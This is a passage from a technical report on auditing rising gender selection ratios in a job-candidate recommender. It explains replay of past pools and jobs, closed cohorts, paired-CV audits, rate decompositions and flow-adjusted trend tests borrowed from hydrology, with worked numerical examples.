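If the fixed database still produces the same slates and the labels have stayed equally reliable, a rise in the recommender's ratio must come from the pool or the jobs. For a top-K series, it could also come from a change in how many people recruiters contact. If the fixed-set ratio has risen too, the auditor can estimate how much of the live rise came from the model and look for other causes of only the remainder.

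The repeat analysis makes the gender labels an unlikely cause at Jobindex, but a change in the software around the model remains possible. Jobindex could still test for this by rescoring some of the April 2023 slates, if it kept the original scores and CV texts. Matching scores would be strong evidence that the model had not changed, while a mismatch would show that it had changed but not when the change happened.

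## Holding the pool fixed: replay, closed cohorts and comparison series

The pool and the jobs both change every month, so an auditor can't separate their effects from the live series alone. But a company with a frozen model can rerun it on any combination of past jobs and past CVs, including combinations that never occurred. If the records are complete, the auditor can use this method, called replay, to calculate the effect of each change.

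### Running each month's jobs on each month's pool

Replay takes four steps:

1. Save the pool every month: each CV that was online, its gender label and the dates it was available.
2. Save the month's jobs as the system received them, with the number of people whom recruiters contacted about each one (K).
3. Run the whole system, including search filters and business rules, on every combination of a month's pool and a month's jobs.
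4. Calculate the ratio for each combination, and enter it in a table with a row for each pool and a column for each set of jobs.

For Jobindex's 27 months, the table would have 729 ratios. The 27 on the diagonal combine each month's jobs with the same month's pool, so they should match the live series. If they don't, the records are incomplete or the software has changed, and the auditor has to resolve that before using the other 702.

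Differences down a column show the effect of the pool, because the jobs stay the same, and differences along a row show the effect of the jobs. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the CV database caused the rise. Jobindex could test this by taking the jobs from April 2023 and checking whether their ratio rises as later pools replace the original one.

In a top-K series, each job keeps its own K, so a change in how many people recruiters contact appears in the job effect. Setting K to 20 for every job would remove that change from the job effect.

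### A two-by-two example

The earlier example had 1,000 women and 1,000 men in office work and the trades. In the new pool, a fifth of the women have moved from office work to the trades. In the new set of jobs, there are 10% more office jobs and 10% fewer jobs in the trades. Replay gives four ratios:

| | Old jobs | New jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Old pool | 0.587 | 0.634 |
| New pool | 0.640 | 0.662 |

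The live series would show only the rise from 0.587 to 0.662, or 0.075. The new pool raises the ratio by 0.053 with the old jobs, and the new jobs raise it by 0.048 with the old pool. The two increases add up to 0.101, 0.026 more than the actual rise.

The difference is an interaction. With the old jobs, the system selects 4% of women in office work and 6% in the trades, so moving to the trades raises a woman's chance by 2 percentage points. With the new jobs, the rates are 4.4% and 5.4%, so the same move raises it by only 1 point. The pool effect is therefore 0.053 with the old jobs and 0.028 with the new ones.

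An auditor should report both figures, or their average, 0.040. The averages for the pool and the jobs add up to the full rise. (Methods that don't use replay also give results that depend on the order of the changes, as the next section explains.)

The pool can also interact with software faults. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces some people's activity with zeros. They simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without knowing who had left.

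One standard method treats every shift as a change in the population. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when people were listening less. When the pipeline had failed, it was off by 0.16, while assuming that the score hadn't changed would have been off by 0.09. When both happened at once, the method was again worse than assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues reproduce each change separately on a fixed set of data with known outcomes and then combine the changes, because the same fault may be harmless in one population and damaging in another. If engineers replaced a recommender's text extraction software halfway through the period, the company should keep both versions and replay each candidate pool with each one.

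### What replay costs

Storage is a minor cost. If a CV file averages 200 kilobytes, 27 monthly copies of 180,000 CVs take up about a terabyte.

Scoring every CV against every job in all 729 combinations would take about 286 billion scores, compared with 10.6 billion for the live slates. But a cross-encoder scores each CV separately, so the company needs to score each version of a CV against each job only once. If there were 500,000 different versions over the 27 months, that would take about 29 billion scores.

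A random sample of 200 jobs a month would reduce this to 2.7 billion. Because the same sampled jobs run on every pool, sampling error largely cancels out of the pool effect, but not out of the job effect.

The company also needs the CVs as they were at the time. According to Jobindex's guide for employers, *Unlock the full potential of the CV Database*, 83% of candidates updated their CV during the year, and 40% did so in the last quarter of 2025. Today's CVs of the people who were online in 2023 would therefore form a pool that never existed. Jobindex lists a log of changes to each CV among the personal data it holds. If the log records the text as well as the fact that it changed, the company may be able to reconstruct past versions.

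Even frequent snapshots can miss data the recommender used. Sadekar and Jiang, in *Time Travel based Feature Generation*, describe a store of past data that Netflix built to test new recommenders. Netflix first collected this data once a day, but it computed recommendations at various times, so the stored data could differ from the data behind a recommendation. The engineers switched to logging data at the moment of scoring, which produced so much that they had to remove duplicates. A monthly snapshot of a CV database would miss anyone who registered on the 3rd and went offline on the 25th, so a dated log of every change is better.

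Deletion is harder to deal with. According to its *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use*, Jobindex permanently deletes a profile three months after the user asks, and anonymizes the data its AI systems used. Keeping those people's full CVs in a snapshot would probably conflict with this policy. But removing them changes the old pools, and not at random, since people may delete their profiles because they have found work. In an earlier example, the ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.42 when 20 recommended women left the pool. Deleting their CVs from an old snapshot would lower the replayed ratio for that month in the same way.

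A company can avoid much of this problem by replaying promptly. Each month, it runs the new jobs on the previous pool and the previous jobs on the new pool, saves the ratios, and deletes the older CVs. That takes 52 extra runs over 27 months instead of 702, and the company never has to keep a snapshot for more than about two months. Adding up the average pool effects from each pair of consecutive months gives the pool's contribution over the whole period.

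Replay also treats the pool and the jobs as independent. In practice, nurses hired in a month with many nursing vacancies are missing from the next month's pool. The pool effect then includes an effect of earlier jobs, which replay can't separate out.

### Following the people who were there at the start

A company that didn't save old CVs may still know who was online on a given date. It can then follow a closed cohort, which includes only people who were in the pool at the start. Each month, the auditor counts the places on the live slates that went to the cohort's women and to its men, and divides each count by the number of that group still online. If the ratio rises as much in the cohort as in the whole pool, the rise doesn't depend on counting new registrants.

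Closed cohorts lose members, which can change the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. Suppose a cohort has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group are in demand. The system selects 10% of the people in demand and 2% of the others, so the ratio starts at 1. After a year, 60% of the women in demand and 40% of the men in demand have left for new jobs, while everyone else remains. The system now selects 30 of 700 women and 40 of 800 men, so the ratio has fallen to 0.86 even though each remaining person's chance of selection is the same as before.

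A website's own rules can also remove people from a closed cohort. Under Jobindex's *Terms and Privacy Policy (Valid up to and including November 1. 2021)*, the company took a CV offline after six months without activity and deleted it after five years offline. If a similar rule applied during the study, the CV of anyone in an April 2023 cohort who stopped using the site that month would have been offline by the end of October.

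An auditor can limit the calculation to people who were online throughout. This removes the effect of departures, but the people who remain were still looking for work, or at least open to offers, after more than two years, so they may not represent everyone else.

### The candidates who had stated their gender

The Jobindex study includes something close to a closed cohort. Kaya and Bogers repeated their analysis with only the CVs whose owners had stated their gender, and they reported that all trends held, with slightly different scores. They did this to check their gender labels. The result is also evidence about the candidate pool, although they don't draw this inference.

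Jobindex had stopped asking for gender 19 months before the study began, so the repeat analysis didn't count anyone who first registered during the study. If the recommender's ratio rose in this group too, new registrations alone can't explain the rise.

Several explanations remain:

- Some of these people left, and others came back. Someone who registered in 2018 and found a job could put their CV online again in 2024, so the group isn't fully closed.
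- The people who stayed could update their CVs, and they gained up to 27 months of experience.
- The jobs may have changed.
- New registrants still competed for places on the slates, even though the repeat analysis didn't count them.

Competition from newcomers could raise the ratio more in a group that excludes them than in the whole pool. In the example with office work and the trades, suppose 250 more men join the trades and the number of places for people in the trades stays at 62. If the extra competition lowers women's and men's chances there by the same proportion, the ratio rises from 0.587 to 0.646 for the whole pool and to 0.669 among the people who were there before. The newcomers cause the entire rise in both cases. Most of the people who lose places are men, because most of those competing in the trades are men.

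The published data suggest that newer users include relatively more men. Women make up 49% of the CVs with a stated gender but 46% of those with a gender inferred from the name. The inferred group includes everyone who has registered since September 2021 and whose name the method could classify. This is weak evidence, because the group also includes earlier users who chose not to answer, and nearly a quarter of CVs have no gender label at all. Still, women's share of the database may have been falling while their ratio rose.

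Kaya and Bogers also leave it unclear how closely the repeat analysis matched the original. They don't give a slope or p-value for it, and "trends" could refer to the general patterns in the paper, such as the higher ratio for contacted candidates. A chart of the top-K ratio for this group would settle this.

### Testing the recruiter-learning explanation

Recruiters may have learned to use the slates better, as Kaya and Bogers suggest, so the best comparison series is the full slate of 100, which depends on the pool, the jobs and the software but not on how recruiters choose from it.

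An auditor should take out the slate's trend before crediting recruiters with a rise. For people contacted from the slate, division does this exactly:

women's chance of contact once on the slate ÷ men's chance = ratio for people contacted from the slate ÷ ratio for the slate

On the checked jobs, these two ratios averaged 0.791 and 0.659. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.20, so a woman on a slate was about 20% more likely than a man on a slate to hear from a recruiter. Part of this difference is probably because recruiters read from the top, where women do better. The ratio for the top K averaged 0.710, which is 1.08 times the ratio for the full slate.

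If recruiters learned to choose more evenly from the slates, the figure of 1.20, which is the contacted ratio divided by the slate's ratio, should have changed over the 27 months. For example, if the slate's ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.69 and the contacted ratio from 0.76 to 0.83, the figure would be 1.21 at the start and 1.20 at the end. The change in the slates would then account for the rise in the contacted ratio, without any learning by recruiters. Kaya and Bogers don't report this figure by month, though they have the data to calculate it.

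Division doesn't work for people whom recruiters found by searching after they checked the slate. The natural comparison for these searches is with searches on jobs where recruiters skipped the slate. The ratio for that second group also rose, though not significantly, as one would expect if a change in the pool or the jobs were raising every ratio. The comparison is imperfect because a recruiter who learns something from the slates may apply it to every search.

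Recruiters can also move the slate series by changing which slates they check, even if the slates themselves stay the same. According to Kaya and Bogers, they often decide based on the job's industry and how difficult it seems. Suppose women are half the pool, and the slates have a ratio of 0.80 for office jobs and 0.50 for jobs in the trades. If half the checked jobs are office jobs, the combined ratio is 0.64. If recruiters start to trust the slates more for office work, and office jobs rise to 60% of those checked, the ratio becomes 0.67.

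This may have happened at Jobindex. The full-slate ratio rose significantly on the checked jobs but not across all jobs, and only the series for checked jobs depends on what recruiters chose to check. This is weak evidence at best, since a significant trend and a non-significant one may not differ from each other. Comparing checked jobs within the same category would help. Jobindex could also hide the slate for a random tenth of jobs, which would give it a comparison group that recruiters hadn't chosen.

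### Identical CVs with different genders

Comparing pairs of candidates who differ only in gender also removes the effect of the pool. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, used such pairs to audit job recommenders on China's four largest job boards between July 2020 and April 2021. A similar method would work for a system that recommends candidates to employers.

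Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 fictitious profiles covering 35 types of job on each board, in four cities and at two ages. They paired each man's profile with a woman's that had the same education, experience and current job and sought the same kind of work. Both profiles went live at the same moment, and the researchers immediately recorded the jobs the board recommended. Over the following weeks, they used each profile to apply three times to its top ten recommendations, to see whether the boards reacted to applications and to recruiters' interest.

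Overall, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience. The gaps were small largely because 87.6% of the recommendations were the same for both members of a pair. Among the jobs recommended to only one member, the gaps were about 1.5% for pay and 7.2% for experience.

The experience gap was already present when the profiles went live, though the pay gap wasn't significant at that point. Neither profile in a pair had any activity yet, and no recruiter had seen either one, so Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards' systems were using declared gender. The profiles also had male or female names, so the audit measured the combined effect of name and declared gender.

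To repeat such an audit for a candidate recommender, a company could copy a sample of real CVs every month, change the name and any other sign of gender in the copies, and score both versions for that month's jobs. Both versions are scored against the same competitors, and their qualifications stay identical even if the pool changes. If the live ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.73 while the average gap between their scores stays the same, the rise probably didn't come from a change in how the model responds to signs of gender.

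With a frozen model, the score gap for the same CVs and jobs can't change, so repeating the test on a fixed set of pairs is a version of the fixed-set scoring check and is most useful when the model might have changed. The gap in rank can still change. If five other candidates score between the two versions of a CV in one month and ten do in another, the same small difference in score produces a larger gap in rank in the second month.

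The two lists in a pair can also differ for reasons unrelated to gender. Zhang and Kuhn note that recommenders may process users one after another or deliberately spread good matches among them. An auditor can measure how much the lists differ for such reasons by including pairs in which both members have the same gender.

The larger limitation is that identical CVs leave out most of the differences between women's and men's CVs. Kaya and Bogers don't say whether the Jobindex model receives names or a gender field. If it receives neither, and nothing else in the text reveals gender, the two versions would get identical scores every month. The top-K ratio could still be around 0.70 because women and men have different jobs, experience and ways of describing them. A shift in any of these could change the live ratio without changing the audit result.

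Zhang and Kuhn say an advantage of their method is that it takes up very little of recruiters' time, since software makes the recommendations. But if outside auditors used it on a candidate recommender, the fictitious people would take real candidates' places on the slates recruiters see, so it is better for the company to run this kind of audit on stored data.

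## Separating the causes when replay is impossible

Replay requires stored CVs and access to the system, and an outside auditor may have neither. The company can often still supply counts. For each month, job category and gender, the auditor needs the number of people in the pool and the number the system selected. With Jobindex's 87 categories, that makes 348 counts a month, which the company can keep after it deletes the CVs.

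### Recomputing each month with the same mix

These counts are enough for standardization, which means recalculating a rate as if the mix of candidates had stayed the same. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference mix of categories for women and another for men, such as each group's mix in the first month.
2. Calculate women's and men's selection rates within each category, month by month.
3. Weight those rates by the reference mix and add them up.
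4. Divide the women's total by the men's.

In the office-and-trades example, the ratio rose from 0.587 to 0.640 because a fifth of the women moved to the trades. Suppose women's selection rate in office work also rises, from 4% to 4.5%.

| | Women selected in office work | Women selected in the trades | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 32 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 0.587 |
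| Later | 27 of 600 | 24 of 400 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 0.680 |
| Later, with the first mix | 36 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 4.8% | 7.5% | 0.640 |

The live ratio rises by 0.093 and the standardized ratio by 0.053. If the auditor uses the later mix as the reference instead, the standardized ratio rises by 0.040, from 0.640 to 0.680.

Some auditors may prefer a single reference mix for both genders. With the whole pool's initial mix (65% office work, 35% trades), the ratio rises from 0.696 to 0.744. It is higher throughout because a common mix also removes the difference between women's and men's occupations. The result is closer to a conditional ratio and less useful for explaining the live series.

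The auditor can standardize for jobs too, if the records show which category of job each person was selected for. In an earlier example, 10% more office jobs and 10% fewer jobs in the trades raised the ratio to 0.634 with the candidate pool unchanged. Dividing the selection rates for office jobs by 1.1 and those for the trades by 0.9 restores the original rates and the ratio of 0.587. This works if the additional jobs draw on the same people as the existing ones.

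### Dividing a change into composition and rates

An auditor who wants to explain the whole rise of 0.093 can use a decomposition named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. It divides a change in a group's overall rate into two parts:

composition = the sum over categories of (change in share × average rate)

rates = the sum over categories of (change in rate × average share)

Each average is the mean of the earlier and later values. The share of women in office work, where their average rate is 4.25%, falls by 20 percentage points, and the share in the trades, where their rate is 6%, rises by the same amount. This change in composition adds 0.2 × (6 − 4.25) = 0.35 percentage points to women's overall rate. The office rate also rises by 0.5 points, and an average of 70% of the women are in office work, so this adds another 0.35 points. Dividing by men's rate of 7.5% shows that each part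 adds about 0.047 to the ratio.

Without the averages, the answer depends on which change the auditor makes first:

| | Due to composition | Due to rates |
|---|---|---|
| Composition changes first | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Rates change first | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.047 | 0.047 |

Averaging over all orders is called the Shapley method, after a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of cooperation. If men's composition and rates change as well, there are four changes and 24 orders, but the auditor needs to compute only 16 ratios to cover them all.

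Another version of Kitagawa's method reports the interaction between composition and rates as a separate term. Here it would give 0.4 points for composition, 0.4 for rates and −0.1 for the interaction. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses this three-part version, with a category for each combination of occupation, industry and seniority.

Both parts need a margin of error, because in a pool this small a change from 32 of 800 to 27 of 600 could easily be chance. Resampling whole jobs, as for the monthly ratio, would give that margin.

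### Adjusting for several characteristics at once

Each added characteristic multiplies the number of categories. Adding four levels of experience and four of education to Jobindex's 87 job categories, for two genders, would produce 2,784 cells, averaging about 65 CVs each. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition avoids dividing the CVs into cells by using a regression to estimate how each characteristic affects the chance of selection. Economists developed it to study wage gaps between groups such as women and men, but to explain a change over time, an auditor compares two periods instead, separately for each gender.

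The part that the characteristics explain is the change in their averages multiplied by their regression slopes. The rest, the "unexplained" part, comes from changes in the slopes and the intercept. In an example where the only characteristic is whether a woman works in the trades, the first period's regression is 4% plus 2 points for women in the trades, and the later one is 4.5% plus 1.5 points. If the share of women who work in the trades rises by 0.2, the explained part is 0.4 points with the first period's slope and 0.3 points with the later one's.

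Kitagawa's method gives the same figures for the two orders. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, the two methods give closely corresponding results when the regression has an indicator for each of Kitagawa's cells. A simpler regression can handle more characteristics, but its results depend on whether it models their effects correctly.

The choice of slopes can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care data. With linear regression, switching which gender supplied the slopes changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a much more complex model, this happened in 76. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but 19 of TabPFN's and two of linear regression's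 were.

In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Calculated with the slopes for women, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's death rate. Calculated with the slopes for men, these differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not significant.

A hiring series could behave the same way. Suppose demand swings from the trades to office work, so that women's rate rises from 4% to 6% in office work and falls from 6% to 4% in the trades. The same fifth of the women move to the trades. Their move raises women's overall rate by 0.4 percentage points at the old rates and lowers it by 0.4 points at the new rates. The Shapley average of these two effects is zero, which would suggest that the move made no difference.

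For this reason, Quintero and colleagues object to reporting only the average and recommend always giving both results. For a fairness series, that adds one line to a table. The average is a reasonable summary if the two results have the same sign, but if they don't, the auditor can't say whether the change in the pool raised or lowered the ratio.

### Machine-learning versions

Researchers face a similar problem, often with hundreds of variables, when they want to know why a deployed model has become less accurate. They usually distinguish a shift in inputs, where the model sees different people, from a shift in outcomes given inputs, where similar people have different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the effects of these two shifts on accuracy. In one example, a model trained to predict employment from West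 Virginia census data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

Their method compares outcomes only among kinds of people who are common in both places or periods. It builds a shared population, in which people of kind x have a weight proportional to:

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of such people in the two populations. For the women in the office-and-trades example, the shares in office work are 0.8 and 0.6, and the shares in the trades are 0.2 and 0.4. The shared population is then 72% office work and 28% trades. Cai and colleagues decompose prediction error, but the arithmetic also works for selection:

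| Step | Women's rate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From the first mix to the shared mix, at the first rates | 4.40% to 4.56% | 0.16 |
| From the first rates to the later rates, in the shared mix | 4.56% to 4.92% | 0.36 |
| From the shared mix to the later mix, at the later rates | 4.92% to 5.10% | 0.18 |

Composition accounts for 0.34 points and rates for 0.36, almost the same as with Kitagawa's method. The machine-learning version is more useful when there are too many characteristics to list every combination. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which population each record came from, then give the most weight in the shared population to records it can't place with confidence.

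A shift in a recommender's "outcomes given inputs" can come from changes in the jobs or the competing candidates as well as in the model, because all three affect a CV's chance of selection.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides the change into three parts: a shift in baseline variables, a shift in the other variables given the baseline, and a shift in outcomes given both. For a recommender, these could be changes in the mix of occupations, in the experience and education of people within each occupation, and in the selection rates of people with similar records. The method then adds a second level of detail, using Shapley values to show how much each variable contributes to the last two parts. It also provides confidence intervals, which matter when one period has little data.

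*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) presents a method for identifying the variables behind a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, without prior knowledge of the dataset. In a hiring audit, such a method might show that the chance of selection had changed mainly for people with little recent experience. Engineers could then check how the software calculates experience.

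Most of this work explains accuracy, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, decomposed a fairness gap. They took a model trained on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested it on X-rays from another. A false positive here was a sick patient whom the model labeled healthy. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates went from −0.1% to 3.2% because the rate rose for both groups, by 3.9% for women and 0.8% for men.

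Separate figures for women and men are a sensible first step for a recommender too, but they are less informative because slates have a fixed length. Unless the number of jobs or the size of the pool changes, women's rate can rise only if men's falls.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) trains two classifiers to predict which of two datasets a record came from. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the outcome. If including the outcome improves the predictions, the relationship between inputs and outcomes must have changed. In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, this method reliably distinguished such changes from shifts in the inputs.

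Its score may be too insensitive for a system that selects few people. The maximum score is about 0.69, and the rise in women's office rate from 4% to 4.5% would add only about 0.00005. In one of Oda's experiments, with images, differences below 0.001 were too small to detect. An auditor could miss a change that matters for the selection-rate ratio unless they had a very large number of records.

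Oda also adapts the method to fairness by having the classifiers predict people's gender or race instead of which dataset they come from. The score then measures how much outcomes still depend on gender or race among people with the same recorded characteristics. Oda found that outcomes depended on sex in this way in US data on income and on criminal defendants. The score measures a disparity at one time, but an auditor could calculate it every month and test for a trend.

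### How a pool change can pass for a model change

These methods hold constant only what their categories or variables capture. Suppose office work consists of receptionists, of whom the system selects 3%, and accountants, of whom it selects 5%. At first, half the women in office work are accountants, so the women's selection rate is 4%. If accountants later make up three-quarters, the rate rises to 4.5%. In that case, the rise that the decomposition attributed to rates, worth about 0.047 of the ratio, came entirely from the pool. With separate categories for receptionists and accountants, the decomposition would attribute the full 0.093 to composition.

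Qualifications that are missing from the records cause the same error. If women gain experience that the company doesn't record, their higher selection rate looks like a change in how the system treats them. An auditor who can measure how many people are qualified can also check the results against Asiaee and Aryan's formula for the selection rate. In the earlier example with a fixed threshold, an increase in qualified women from 10% to 15% should raise the ratio from 0.68 to 0.84. If the ratio rose to 0.90 instead, the extra 0.06 would need another explanation.

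Competition is harder to deal with because it changes the selection rates. In the original office-and-trades example, 57 places go to office workers and 62 to people in the trades. Suppose those numbers stay fixed when 200 women move to the trades, and that competition changes women's and men's chances within a field by the same proportion. Selection rates then fall in the trades and rise in office work, and the ratio rises from 0.587 to 0.677. Standardizing to the first mix lowers the ratio only to 0.666, so the auditor would conclude that rates caused almost the whole rise, although the only thing that changed was where the women worked. With replay, the auditor would attribute the rise to the pool, because replay lets the new candidates compete.

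A fourth problem is a lack of overlap between the candidates in different periods. If a category had no women in 2023, there is no earlier selection rate for women to compare with the later one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a shift in outcomes given inputs is then ill-defined, so more data of the same kind won't help. CVs written with chatbots could cause this problem, since there were few such CVs when the Jobindex series began.

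Cai and colleagues count the effect of new kinds of people as a shift in inputs. If an update changed only how the system scores chatbot-written CVs, much of its effect could therefore be attributed to the candidate pool. Oda's score is zero where the candidates from the two periods don't overlap, and he proves that its maximum falls as the periods become easier to tell apart. A low score is then inconclusive, and he recommends deferring a decision.

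An auditor with only overall figures can't separate a change in the model from a change in the candidate pool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to about 9% in the same period. Halving both groups' rates would have narrowed the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the ratio between the two rates must also have moved toward parity. But the audit concludes that aggregated data can't show whether fairness improved or a different selection of people reached that stage.

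### How hydrologists remove the effect of river flow

Monthly aggregates still allow a more modest test, which checks whether the ratio rose more than a measured change in the pool would predict. Hydrologists solved a version of this problem in the early 1980s. A pollutant's concentration in a river depends on how much water is flowing. Rain dilutes some pollutants and washes others in from the land, so a few dry years can look like a change in pollution.

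Hirsch, Slack and Smith (1981), in *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*, therefore tested the flow-adjusted concentration:

flow-adjusted concentration = measured concentration − concentration expected at that month's flow

The expected value comes from a regression of concentration on flow. For a fairness series, the ratio replaces the concentration, and an index of the pool replaces the flow. Any remaining change in the ratio for a given pool could come from the model, the jobs, or something about the pool that the index misses.

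Hirsch and colleagues analyzed 80 monthly measurements of phosphorus in California's Klamath River from 1972 to 1979. The concentration fell significantly (p = .007), but flow also tended to fall, and it accounted for 84% of the variation in concentration. Once they adjusted for flow, the trend was no longer significant (p = .43).

Adjustment can also reveal a trend. The US Geological Survey's *Branch of Systems Analysis Technical Memorandum 91.1* (1991) describes dissolved solids in the James River in South Dakota. The unadjusted trend was not significant (p = .47). After the analysts removed the variation due to flow, the estimated slope doubled and the p-value fell to .0001.

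USGS advises against the adjustment when human activity, such as a diversion, has altered the flow. The equivalent in hiring is a candidate pool that the recommender affects. USGS also notes that analysts may not want to adjust when judging whether the water is safe to use. Similarly, the unadjusted ratio is the better measure of how often the system recommends the women in the pool, whatever the reason.

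More recent work combines adjustment with decomposition. In *Water-quality trends in US rivers*, Murphy and Sprague (2019) divided trends at 370 sites from 1982 to 2012 into the parts due to streamflow and to watershed management, such as pollution controls. Management had the larger effect for most records.

### Trend tests with a pool index

The partial Mann-Kendall test adjusts the test statistic, S, instead of the data. The formula below follows *Partial Mann-Kendall Trend Test* (2023), the documentation for a function in the R language:

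Z = (S of the ratio − r × S of the index) / √[(1 − r²) × Var(S)]

The numerator subtracts the part of the ratio's S that the index's S predicts. The denominator is smaller than in the plain test because part of the chance variation has gone too. The correlation r is between the two S statistics, and for n months it is:

r = [K + 4 × (sum of rank products) − n(n + 1)²] / [3 × Var(S)]

K is the number of pairs of months in which the ratio and the index move in the same direction, minus the number in which they move in opposite directions. To compute the rank products, the analyst ranks the months by ratio and by index, then multiplies each month's two ranks.

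Suppose women in the office-and-trades pool gradually move to the trades over ten months, and the auditor uses their share in the trades as the index.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the trades (%) | 21 | 27 | 20 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| Ratio | 0.585 | 0.604 | 0.590 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.598 | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.613 |

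For the ratio, S is 27, which is significant in the plain test (p = .020). For the index, S is 29. K is 27, the rank products add up to 368, and Var(S) is 125, so r is 0.77. The index predicts 0.77 × 29, or 22.3, of the ratio's 27. The remaining 4.7 has a standard deviation of 7.1, which gives a Z of 0.65 and a p-value of .51, so there is no good evidence that the ratio rose more than the index predicts.

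Libiseller and Grimvall (2002), in *Performance of partial Mann–Kendall tests for trend detection*, found in simulations that including a relevant covariate can raise the test's power much more than including an irrelevant one lowers it. The normal approximation worked well unless a series had fewer than ten observations or the S statistics were very strongly correlated. The formula above does not allow for serial correlation, so a monthly fairness series would probably need the version they studied that does.

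The result for the Jobindex top-K series can depend heavily on the choice of pool index. With 27 months and an S of 111, the plain Z is about 2.3. Suppose a pool index has an r of 0.5. If the index rises with a tau of 0.4, the partial Z is 0.98 and the trend is no longer significant. If the index has no trend, Z increases to 2.67, because the adjustment removes only noise. Jobindex's monthly figures could show which case is closer.

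Another option is to regress the monthly ratio on the index, then test the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted ratios) for a trend. Hirsch and colleagues did this for rivers. But Alley (1988), in *Using exogenous variables in testing for monotonic trends in hydrologic time series*, showed that this two-stage approach tends to underestimate the trend and loses some power. If the index also rises over time, the regression attributes part of any separate trend in the ratio to the index.

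Alley's adjusted-variable test corrects this in three steps:

1. Regress the ratio on the index and keep the residuals.
2. Regress the month number on the index and keep those residuals too.
3. Run the Mann-Kendall test on the first set of residuals, with the months in the order of the second set.

In the ten-month example, the two-stage approach gives an S of 5 (p = .72) and Alley's test gives an S of 15 (p = .21). Neither result is significant, but the two-stage approach finds much less of a trend. Alley's simulations showed that his test generally has more power and estimates the slope more reliably. *Trend Analysis*, a chapter in the textbook *Statistical Methods in Water Resources*, describes the gain in power as small but distinct.

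According to the chapter, these tests look for a change of the same size at every level of flow. If a software update raised the ratio when many women were in the trades and lowered it when few were, the two effects could cancel out. A regression that includes the product of the index and time can detect such a change.

### When time is the only connection

Two series that both rise will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. In the ten-month example, suppose the auditor replaces the pool index with the month number, which contains no information about candidates. The ratio's S is still 27, the month number's S is 45, and r is 0.72. The partial test gives a Z of −0.68, so the month number appears to explain the rise as thoroughly as the pool index did. Anything else that rose steadily would do the same, such as the size of the database or the number of people who use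 chatbots.

With Alley's test, the problem is at least easy to see. A regression of the month number on itself leaves no residuals, so there is nothing to test. When an index rises almost in a straight line, the residuals are tiny and the test has very little power.

The auditor can also check whether the index and the ratio move together from one month to the next. In the example, their monthly changes have a correlation of 0.48, which has the expected sign but is not statistically significant with only nine changes.

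Where category counts exist, it is better to calculate the pool's effect than to estimate it from two rising series. With selection rates of 4% and 6% for women and 7.5% for men, the expected ratio is (4 + 2 × the share of women who are in the trades) ÷ 7.5. In month 1, that share is 0.21, so the expected ratio is 0.589. Subtracting each month's expected ratio from the actual one leaves a series with an S of exactly 0. The month number can't produce this result by accident, because the formula uses only the pool's composition and fixed selection rates. The calculation still requires categories fine enough to separate the receptionists from the accountants, and selection rates that don't change when the competition does.

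## Fairness drift in other systems

Researchers have also tracked fairness over time in two other hiring systems, a set of hospital prediction models and a county's property assessments. The two hiring teams had little access to the systems that produced the scores they studied, and neither could identify a cause. The hospital and property researchers made more progress in identifying causes, but they measured errors in predictions and valuations rather than selection from a pool.

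### Barcelona Activa: a shrinking gap and a rising ratio

*Applied and Filtered* covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs at Barcelona's public employment agency from September 2017 to September 2022. For each vacancy, an analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, runs them on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and shortlists candidates from the results.

As mentioned earlier, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3 while the overall rate halved. A gap in points shrinks whenever all rates fall, because it depends on the level of the rates as well as on the ratio between them:

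gap = men's rate × (1 − ratio)

If the ratio between the two groups' rates stays the same and men's rate halves, the gap between the rates also halves. The table gives estimated rates for both groups, assuming that men had the higher rate in both years and that women made up 51.5% of the pairings, which was their share of registered candidates.

| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap in points | Ratio |
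|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14.8% | 21.3% | 6.5 | 0.70 |
| If both 2017 rates had halved | 7.4% | 10.7% | 3.3 | 0.70 |
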